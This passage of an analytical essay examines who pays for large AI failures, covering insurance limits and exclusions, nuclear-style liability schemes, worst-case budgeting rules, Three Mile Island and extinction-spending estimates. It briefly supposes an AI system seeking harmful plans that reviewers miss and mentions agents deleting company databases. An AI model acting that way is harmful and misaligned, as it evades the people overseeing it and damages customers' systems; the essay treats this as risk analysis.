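OpenAI has strengthened both its barriers and its halt system since July, so its record gives little sign that preparation has displaced prevention. But it did so under intense public scrutiny, and other companies might not do the same. The September incident also supports Mengesha's argument. The barrier failed, but the company found out within minutes because it had paid for monitoring.

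Developers have good reason to spend more on responding to repairable losses, as long as they test their response. But they should choose safeguards against deaths and other irreparable harm as if they had no response budget.

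## Who pays when a loss exceeds what the developer holds?

If a firm with $400 million of capital has a failure that does $1 billion of damage, it loses everything it owns, and its victims or somebody else must bear the other $600 million. If the chance of such a failure is 1% a year, it costs society an average of $10 million a year, of which the firm bears only $4 million.

Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if it owns too little to pay the damages a court could order. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent its largest failures. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and halves the chance of the $1 billion failure. The safeguard is worth buying for society, which saves $5 million a year, but the firm saves only $2 million and so does better without it. If the failure did $10 billion of damage instead, the safeguard would save society $50 million a year and still save the firm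 only $2 million.

Voluntary insurance doesn't solve this, because cover for the whole $1 billion would cost the firm at least $10 million a year and most of the benefit would go to the victims. If the law required this cover, the safeguard could cut the premium by $5 million, and the firm would gain by spending the $3 million on the safeguard. But the insurer would have to be able to check that the safeguard works before lowering the premium.

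Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce it. The risk of bankruptcy also has an effect in the other direction. It makes precautions slightly cheaper for a firm's owners, because victims of a bankrupt firm can't claim money the firm has already spent on precautions. This hardly matters for a rare failure. With the safeguard in place, the firm has a 0.5% chance of bankruptcy from this failure, so the effect is worth about $15,000 a year on a $3 million safeguard.

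### Are the largest AI developers judgment-proof?

Trout asked which AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it. Many AI start-ups could not have done so in 2025, though Trout thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors.

Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand by the time it filed to go public in October 2026. It could cover a $20 billion loss, but not a $200 billion one. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so in a bankruptcy the victims might have to compete with its suppliers for what was left.

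Trout concludes that other pressures matter more than limited assets for the leading developers. They are racing for market share, and a company that fears falling behind this year may give little thought to a lawsuit that will probably never come. Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The arithmetic is consistent with that guess, since a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion liability costs an average of $20 million a year, which is very little for a company that takes in billions.

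The judgment-proof problem is much more serious for smaller developers and for the many companies that build products on other firms' models.

### What insurers would cover in late 2026

The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, contrasts this with specialist insurers' estimates of potential liabilities, which run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, according to the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, but nobody sells it.

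A $50 million policy would pay a twentieth of the hypothetical firm's $1 billion loss. The same payout would add less than 0.04% to Anthropic's cash. Large developers still buy such policies, partly to reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk. Insurers often run simulated tests of the AI system before agreeing to cover it.

More than 90% of insured AI risk is covered by ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to the broker Aon. Insurers call this *silent* cover, and they are starting to remove it. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering one for AI agents. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals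 About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

These filings let insurers exclude AI, but many have not yet done so. Some of the wording is very broad. According to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*, the insurer W. R. Berkley asked to exclude claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it will advise clients to seek cover from other insurers if they do.

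The new policies written for AI have gaps too. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most modern AI agents.

In share-offering documents filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a passage quoted by the National Law Review. It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Insurers and brokers give much the same account of the market. Their agreement matters because companies that sell shares usually list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list takes up nearly a third of a 335-page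 filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Semafor reported in 2025 that Anthropic would already have to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds.

### One large loss and many linked ones

Insurers can cope with a large loss if they know its limit in advance and can share it. If 50 insurers split a $1 billion policy on an airline equally, a crash costs each of them at most $20 million. A crash at one airline also doesn't normally cause crashes at others.

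Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of a full claim. The insurer pays $100 million in an average year. If the claims are independent, they exceed $200 million less than once in 600 years, so a reserve of $200 million is quite safe.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in it that hits them all once a century. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the insurer's average loss is still $100 million a year. But in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, fifty times its reserve. Even if only 270 customers use the faulty model, the insurer owes $2.7 billion. Selling more policies makes independent losses more predictable, but it increases what the insurer owes when one fault hits many customers at once.

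Insurers can protect themselves by refusing to cover the shared cause. Trout and colleagues advise them, for now, to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the AI model. This is prudent for the insurer, but it may leave the customer insured against its own agent's mistakes and uninsured against a bad update from the supplier, which could be the customer's worst plausible failure.

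A surprise loss can also make insurers withdraw. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. By contrast, the NotPetya computer attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums that year. They knew about the danger and had limited how much they would pay for it. Trout reviewed four kinds of disaster and found that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even with little data, and that the ruinous losses come from dangers they never considered.

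### The $100 billion scenario

In Trout and colleagues' worst case for AI, a withdrawal of this kind helps turn about $100 billion of direct damage into several trillion dollars of losses to the American economy. The losses build up over five years as companies refuse to use AI without cover and investors pull out.

Trout and colleagues again use the September 11 attacks as their precedent. Afterward, nobody would sell insurance that banks required borrowers to have, so construction projects stopped. Airlines couldn't meet their insurance requirements either, and the government had to step in. Trout and colleagues estimate the American losses at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion from deaths and destroyed property.

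The 2001 precedent supports the mechanism better than it supports the size of the estimated loss. In 2001, total losses were less than three times the direct damage, while in the AI scenario they would be more than twenty times. AI companies do make up a much larger part of the American economy and stock market than airlines and builders did, but the report's estimate of trillions comes from cyberattack scenarios rather than a model of an AI disaster.

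Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and several more work for insurers and brokers. They also have a commercial interest in the subject, because a large uninsured risk is a reason to buy what their companies sell. The other co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to the report, they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

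### Six sources of money

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion in total, and almost none for larger ones. They suggest combining several other sources of money with insurance:

| Source | Who bears the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own capital | Its owners | It runs out when the developer goes bankrupt |
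| Commercial insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | Limits are low, and linked losses are often excluded |
| A mutual | The developers that belong to it | There are few members, and one flaw could hit several |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | They are expensive and need a precise trigger |
| Shared liability | The other developers | Careful companies pay for a careless one |
| A government backstop | Taxpayers | Developers may take less care if it is free |

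A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its customers. If six developers each pledge $1 billion, the mutual can pay up to $6 billion, or $5 billion if the developer at fault is bankrupt and hasn't yet paid its share. Its members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer and would have a reason to watch one another. In the nuclear industry, members of the mutual must join an institute that inspects their plants. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), that institute once got a power company's chief executive dismissed by showing its ignored warnings to the board and the regulator.

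With a *catastrophe bond*, investors put money into a trust and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, the trust uses some or all of the money to pay claims. Because the trust already holds the cash, victims don't depend on the investors' ability to pay later. But investors need a way to estimate the risk, and developers know far more about it than they do. Even for cyber risk, which insurers have covered for decades, these bonds make up only about 0.5% of the market.

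Under *shared liability*, the rest of the industry pays what a bankrupt developer still owes. This gives developers a reason to object when a competitor is reckless. A large enough debt could also bankrupt several companies at once.

Governments often end up paying for disasters whether or not they have promised to. Trout and colleagues argue that a government should therefore agree the terms of its support beforehand, so that it can ask for safety measures or a fee in return. The American terrorism insurance programme set up after 2001 gave insurers the confidence to sell cover again. But it is a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it made those it protects less careful.

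### The nuclear precedent

American power companies largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made them buy it and promised government help with anything larger, and insurers pooled their money to provide the cover. Trout and colleagues give approximate figures for the present arrangement:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Insurers | About $500 million |
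| Second | All the nuclear operators together | About $13 billion |
| Third | The government | Whatever it agrees to pay beyond that |

The act also caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the first two layers would pay $13.5 billion, and the other $86.5 billion would fall on the government or the victims.

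Some countries have smaller layers of compensation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability sets minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together, for a total of €1.5 billion.

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes similar rules for AI incidents that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The developer would be liable even if nobody could prove it was careless. Victims could sue only the developer, so they wouldn't have to work out which of several suppliers was at fault. The developer's liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

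Trout argues that a cap on liability need not favour the developer over its victims, because bankruptcy already limits what they can collect. If a firm with $400 million must insure itself for $2 billion, victims of a very large failure could collect five times as much as before, even with liability capped at $2 billion. Trout also doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, since it might only make them do less business.

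Making one company liable also has a drawback, because outsiders couldn't sue a customer that caused an accident by giving an agent far too much access to its systems. Trout expects developers to have more control over the risk than customers do, and expects the difference to grow as agents become more independent. Developers seem less likely to have more control over failures like the deletions of company databases, where the customer's passwords and backups mattered as much as the model did.

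The nuclear arrangement would be hard to copy for other reasons too. Its second layer spreads the cost over dozens of reactors, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and five of them would have to pay $2.6 billion each to match it. It is usually clear when a reactor has had an accident and who runs it, while *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes about what counts as an AI incident. Insurers may also not offer much more cover as they gain experience. After inflation, the American nuclear insurers' maximum cover is not substantially higher than it was in 1957.

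### Does insurance make firms safer?

Insured people tend to take less care, which economists call *moral hazard*. An insurer can counter it by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst. Trout examined when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard in a 2025 article.

They can do so only if firms were taking too little care to begin with. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gets only part of the benefit and may decide the work costs too much. An insurer that covers the whole street gets most of the benefit, so it has more reason to pay for the work or require it. Research on AI safety is similar, because a developer that pays for a discovery can't easily stop its competitors from using it.

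Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare disasters that harm bystanders. Unlike customers, bystanders can't stop buying from a company whose product keeps failing. Specialist insurers and mutuals tend to prevent more losses than general insurers.

Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers inspect the plants it covers. The insurer adds a surcharge for plants it rates poorly, and its ratings broadly agree with the regulator's reports. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor core damage about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate.

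Some insurers, however, have helped customers hide damaging information instead of fixing the problem. If courts hold firms liable only when they fall below the industry's usual standard, a dominant insurer may even prefer that standard to stay low. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point out that cyber insurers have struggled to tell how risky each customer is, and they expect AI risk to be even harder to judge. Trout accepts that this is a serious difficulty but replies that insurers can still require particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do with a second proof of identity at login. They can also charge more to companies that use AI more widely.

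How much an insurer does to prevent a disaster depends on how much of the damage it would pay for. If its payout is limited to $50 million and the failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, it expects to lose $500,000 a year, however far the damage exceeds the limit, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on inspections. If the limit is $2 billion and the damage is at least that large, it expects to lose $20 million a year, and the inspections may be worthwhile.

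Trout therefore opposes a broad law that would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and do little to prevent them. Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy about $2 billion or more of cover each for named catastrophes. These developers couldn't use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because the risk would stay with the same owners and managers.

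Such a law might fail because nobody would sell the insurance. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and mostly to refuse anything much above $500 million. The hypothetical firm needs $600 million beyond its capital. That cover should cost about $6 million a year by the firm's own estimate of a 1% risk, but it would cost $36 million to $60 million at those rates. Trout suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, and making insurers pool their money if developers won't form one.

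The case for insurance as a form of regulation is plausible, but much of it is theoretical. Trout doesn't estimate how many accidents such a law would prevent, and the strongest examples come from industries where a few specialised insurers had decades to learn. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the article.

### Harms that money cannot compensate

These arrangements all assume that someone survives to receive the money and that the money would help. Money can't compensate people who have died. Anthropic's share-offering documents also mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and after human extinction there would be no courts, insurers or taxpayers. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), also by Trout, points out that governments are judgment-proof against such a harm too.

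The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for these risks when smaller accidents happen. If an agent caused modest damage in a way that suggested it could have done far worse, a court could add *punitive damages*, a penalty on top of compensation. Developers would then have a reason to prevent these smaller accidents as well as the disaster. But a disaster might come without a smaller accident first, and Trout doubts that courts could easily identify harms that reliably signal one.

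Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on the risk and spend the money on research to reduce it. Nobody knows the right fee, but the government could collect it while the research might still help, whereas a court can award damages only after the harm is done.

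## Should the worst plausible failure set the budget?

The hypothetical firm with $400 million of capital makes 200 small errors every year. It also has a 20% annual chance of a $30 million failure and a 1% chance of a $1 billion one. Depending on the rule it follows, it could set aside anything from $4 million to just over $1 billion:

| Rule | Amount set aside | Shortfall if the $1 billion failure happens |
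|---|---|---|
| Usual year | $4 million | $1,000 million |
| Average year | $20 million | $984 million |
| Value at risk at 99% | $34 million | $970 million |
| Value at risk at 99.5% | $1,004 million | None |
| Worst plausible single failure | $1,000 million | $4 million |

The shortfall includes that year's small errors but assumes that the $30 million failure doesn't happen as well.

Budgeting for the average year is barely safer than budgeting for the usual one. The firm loses either $4 million or at least $34 million in a year, so a $20 million budget runs out in the same one year in five as a $4 million budget. If the $1 billion failure happens, the first three budgets are almost equally useless.

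Value at risk is about 30 times as high at 99.5% as at 99%, because the rare failure, which has a 1% probability, affects the 99.5% figure but not the 99% figure. Choosing 99.5% only moves this jump to a failure probability of 0.5%. If the failure's estimated probability were slightly below that, value at risk would fall back to $34 million.

Such small changes in probability don't affect the budget under the worst-failure rule, but it drops to $30 million if the firm's experts decide that the $1 billion failure is too unlikely to plan for. A manager who wants a smaller budget can argue about plausibility as easily as about percentiles, but an argument about plausibility is at least about a particular event, which outsiders can examine.

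### Prevention and reserves

The firm would hold these amounts in reserve rather than spend them each year. A $1 billion reserve is still there after a year without a failure, whereas money spent on a safeguard is gone. But if raising and holding another $600 million costs the firm 5% a year, it pays $30 million a year to prepare for a failure that costs $10 million a year on average.

Suppose a safeguard costs $12 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the $1 billion failure from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $5 million in losses a year, so on that calculation it isn't worth buying. It pays for itself only if the failure would cost at least $2.4 billion, because 0.5% of $2.4 billion is $12 million.

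The harm might be large enough to justify the safeguard. If clients lost another $1.5 billion because their own businesses stopped, the total would be $2.5 billion, and the safeguard's benefit to society would just cover its cost. The safeguard still wouldn't be worth the money to the firm's owners, because they can't lose more than the firm has.

One event can justify very different amounts for prevention and for response. If the $1 billion failure corrupts clients' records, separate backups might cost $2 million a year and limit the damage to $200 million. They would save $8 million a year on average, far more than the $12 million safeguard saves, and reduce the loss to an amount the firm's capital can cover. For a gas release that kills people, nearly all the money should go into prevention.

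### When the firm can't recover

A firm that the $1 billion failure bankrupts in its tenth year has no later earnings to cover the loss, but averaging assumes that the failure is one bad year in a hundred, which the other 99 can pay for. At 1% a year, a firm has about a 39% chance of suffering the failure within 50 years. The safeguard would cut that to 22%.

Counting the lost years of earnings makes the safeguard look better. Suppose the firm earns $50 million a year and would otherwise have lasted another 40 years. Its lost earnings come to $2 billion, and adding the original $1 billion brings the harm to $3 billion, above the safeguard's break-even point of $2.4 billion. However, money decades away is worth less today. At a discount rate of 5%, the lost earnings are worth about $860 million, the total harm is $1.86 billion, and the safeguard again costs more than it saves.

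Ruin is also less serious for people who can spread the risk. An investor with small stakes in 100 such firms can accept one failure a year, but a client whose only records are with one firm can't accept that firm's failure. Humanity has nobody to share the risk of extinction with.

### Different reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. The most compelling is that a person or AI system is looking for the weak point. If ten clever people review the plans of an AI system that is trying to do harm, it will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if only a tiny share of its possible plans are harmful.

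Suppose a payment agent pays twice whenever an invoice uses a certain format, which appears in one invoice in a million. At 10,000 invoices a day, honest suppliers would trigger the fault about once every 100 days. A thief who discovered it could use that format for every invoice, so the firm can't use the accident rate to estimate the loss from theft.

Training an AI model is different, because the training process isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half the models it might produce are safe, the developer has a 50% chance of getting a safe one, so the number of dangerous models matters, not just whether one exists. Shlegeris admits he has mixed up these two cases.

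Other reasons to plan for the worst concern where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Researchers may also want to work where they can make the most difference. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as work accumulates, a piece of work helps about 25 times as much when disaster has a 50% chance as when it has a 1% or 99% chance. Researchers who think disaster is unlikely should therefore concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect, but those who think it is very likely should concentrate on better ones. This is therefore not a general argument for planning for the worst.

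Many unlikely failures can add up to a sizable risk. If 100 independent failures each have a 0.1% chance of happening in a given year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will. This supports looking into far-fetched failures, but it counts against spending the whole budget on any one of them.

### The dismal theorem

Another argument for the rule is that nobody knows the probabilities of extreme events well enough to calculate an average. The economist Martin Weitzman stated this argument mathematically as the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

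Let C be a society's future consumption after it has paid for any damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a standard model, its value is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a society whose consumption has halved values an extra dollar four times as much. In the notation of *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the amount it would give up today for one extra, certain unit of future consumption is:

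E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here y is the logarithm of C, f(y) is its probability density, and β is a discount for waiting. As consumption approaches zero, y falls without limit and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The total stays finite only if f(y) shrinks fast enough to compensate.

Weitzman argues that as disasters get worse, their probabilities don't fall fast enough to offset the greater harm. People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary by using limited experience, which contains few or no extreme disasters. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns a thin tail into a heavy one, whose probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially. The expected value of having a little more to consume after a disaster is then infinite, so society should apparently give up almost anything for it. Assuming a minimum level of consumption makes this value finite but dependent on the minimum chosen,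 much as the average of a very heavy-tailed loss depends on its cap.

Weitzman's example was global warming. He used 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils to estimate about a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, and that uncertainty was part of his argument. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

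William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a heavy tail is not enough to produce the result. Suppose that, near zero, the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k, so a lower k means a heavier tail. Expected welfare is then finite if:

k + 2 − η > 0

If k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, each tenfold step towards zero consumption adds a tenth as much to the expected harm as the step before, so the total stays finite. If k is 1 and η is 3.5, each step adds about three times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit. The theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy, aversion to risk is very strong, or both. Nordhaus examined past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem heavy enough.

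The infinite case also leads to absurd decisions. Suppose deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions about the value of consumption, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. An organisation that followed such a rule could spend its entire budget on one remote danger and still face others just as bad. Nordhaus adds that the theorem doesn't include any choice of policy. If nobody can deflect the asteroid, even an infinite expected loss is no reason to spend money trying.

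Nordhaus still thinks that extreme events sometimes matter enormously, and proposes a practical way to check when they do. A planner deciding how far to build from a geological fault might consider only earthquakes that happen at least once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for once in 1,000 and once in 10,000. If the safe distance stays near 100 metres, the planner can stop. If it rises from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, the decision depends heavily on the rarest earthquakes.

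An AI company can do the same with its reserve. If the reserve keeps growing as the company includes rarer failures, holding more money won't solve the problem, and the company should limit what its agents can reach.

### Precaution without probabilities

Sunstein (2006) makes a less mathematical case for special precautions in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He points out that politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Managers who expect to change jobs in three years have a similar reason to delay.

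Sometimes a planner can decide without knowing the probabilities. In an example from Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’*, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the regulation is worth adopting. The $12 million safeguard is harder to judge because its cost falls within the range of its possible benefits. If the failure would do between $1 billion and $10 billion of harm, the safeguard saves between $5 million and $50 million a year.

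Planners could then use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take the second option.

Gardiner relies on three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the extra gains from taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. The decision to keep the emergency plan out of AI agents' reach easily meets these conditions.

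In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, a "terrible idea" for regulation in general. He objects that the argument for it is trivial when precaution costs almost nothing, and that precaution usually costs a lot. Removing every worst case associated with AI would also remove large gains in health, safety and income. He finds the rule attractive when the worst cases are bad or likely enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify removing them. It may also make sense if the distribution of harms has a heavy tail or nobody can assign probabilities, although high costs and lost benefits then make the decision difficult. These conditions give maximin a much narrower role than setting a whole budget.

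### Several catastrophes at once

A planner who considers one disaster at a time can justify spending more than society has. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example of two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents it. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date.

With the other disaster still coming, society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one. Each project therefore seems worth its 35% cost. But society would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, because giving up more hurts more when people have less. Martin and Pindyck score the choices on a scale where a less negative number is better:

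| Choice | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one. Starting with the worst disaster isn't always right either. In another of their examples, with three disasters, society does best to prevent the second and third and accept the first, even though it would choose to prevent the first if it could prevent only one.

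They also compared seven real dangers, using figures they describe as speculative. If society is moderately averse to risk, it should prevent five of them but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If it is more averse, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

This problem arises only when projects are large compared with the money available. A company earning billions can judge a $12 million safeguard on its own merits, but a firm with $30 million a year to spend can't buy three of them, even if each looks worthwhile, so it has to compare combinations.

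### Three Mile Island

Planning for the largest failure can also lead people to neglect likelier ones. The usual example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that American regulators had concentrated on large breaks in the pipes that carry a reactor's cooling water and had paid too little attention to small leaks.

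The leak began when a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve had shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps started automatically. But the water level in one part of the system looked high, and the operators had learned to worry about overfilling it, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged, and parts of it melted. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

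The control room made the problem harder to understand. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key instruments were on the back of the control panel. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind.

There had been warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and its operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and staff stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote that core damage would have been possible, perhaps probable, at full power. A regulator and an engineer at another power company raised related concerns, but nobody told the companies running the plants how their operators should respond.

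The regulators already had a study that could have changed their priorities, the Reactor Safety Study of 1974, known as WASH-1400. It estimated the probabilities of different chains of failures and showed that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks used for design, and could have the same consequences. By the time of the accident, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the commission thought an accident like it should have been expected after that much operation. The commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, or more if the owners couldn't repair the plant.

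The commission gave hydrogen as an example of what the regulators had missed. During licensing, the company and the regulators had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, a small leak produced enough hydrogen within ten hours to burn or explode inside the containment building.

One commissioner disagreed with that example in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*. Pigford argued that an analysis of a break of any size would have predicted large amounts of hydrogen if analysts had assumed that operators would cut the emergency cooling so drastically. He blamed the failure to consider what operators might do, rather than the study of large breaks. He also denied that the regulators had considered only one failure at a time. Despite its name, their "single-failure" test combined an initial fault with the loss of one power source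 and the failure of another important component.

Pigford stressed that the containment building had worked. Very little radioactivity escaped, and the commission's staff calculated that the building would have protected the public even after a complete meltdown. Equipment designed for severe accidents kept a small, badly managed accident from becoming a public disaster, which supports planning for the worst.

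But Pigford also criticised the regulators for having no numerical safety goals and for spending too much effort on issues that hardly affected the risk. That part of his dissent supports the commission's case against concentrating on large breaks.

The regulators had also ranked accidents by the size of the leak rather than by the harm it could cause. A small leak could destroy a core too, so they should have counted it among the worst plausible failures. An AI company would make the same mistake if it prepared for the theft of its whole model but not for a wrong setting in a customer's agent that could do as much damage.

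After the accident, the regulators relied more on probabilistic assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of many chains of failures. Under their later safety goals, a plant should add less than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks of early death and cancer. They also kept their worst-case rules, which used design-basis accidents.

### How much to spend on preventing extinction

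Cost-benefit analysis can justify very large budgets without a special rule for the worst case. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what the United States should spend on reducing the chance that AI causes human extinction. The main calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Without any spending, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
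- Spending could remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the part that can be removed.
- Each life is worth $10 million, a typical figure in American safety regulation.
- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, the best amount is 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

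| Changed assumption | Best annual spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's income removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Each life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. With the other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is below roughly 0.3%. Unlike the asteroid calculation, this one doesn't justify spending heavily on every tiny probability.

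Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones suggests at least 1% of national income, or more than $310 billion a year.

The estimate is weakest on how much the spending would achieve. Jones has no data on how far a year's income would reduce the risk of extinction, so the simulations draw that figure evenly from 0% to 99%. If nobody knows how to use the money well, the best level of spending in the model is little or nothing, however bad the outcome. The estimate is also for a whole country, and a company would have to work out which of its own measures reduce the risk.

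### A floor, with cost-benefit analysis above it

Many industries combine the two approaches. They limit the probability of the gravest failures, then reduce the remaining risk as long as the cost is reasonable. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects some of these limits. An American standard for new buildings allows about a 1-in-33,000 chance a year of a gradual, local failure in an ordinary home, but only 1 in 10 million for the sudden, widespread collapse of a hospital. For American nuclear plants, the usual figures are 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactivity.

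Britain's grid operator does something similar when it covers the loss of any single generator and uses costs and probabilities to decide how much more to buy. The hypothetical firm could start with the requirement that no plausible single failure may cost more than its $400 million of capital. It could then buy any other measure that saves more than it costs:

| Measure | Annual cost | Average annual saving | Decision |
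|---|---|---|---|
| Send updates to a quarter of clients at a time, limiting the rare failure to $250 million | $3 million | $7.5 million | Buy, to meet the floor |
| Check large payments twice, halving the chance of the $30 million failure | $2 million | $3 million | Buy |
| Correct half of the small errors automatically | $1 million | $2 million | Buy |
| Halve the chance of the rare failure, once it is limited to $250 million | $12 million | $1.25 million | Reject |

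The firm spends $6 million a year, and its average losses fall from $20 million to $7.5 million. If it had looked only at its worst failure, it would have missed the second and third measures, which save $5 million a year for $3 million.

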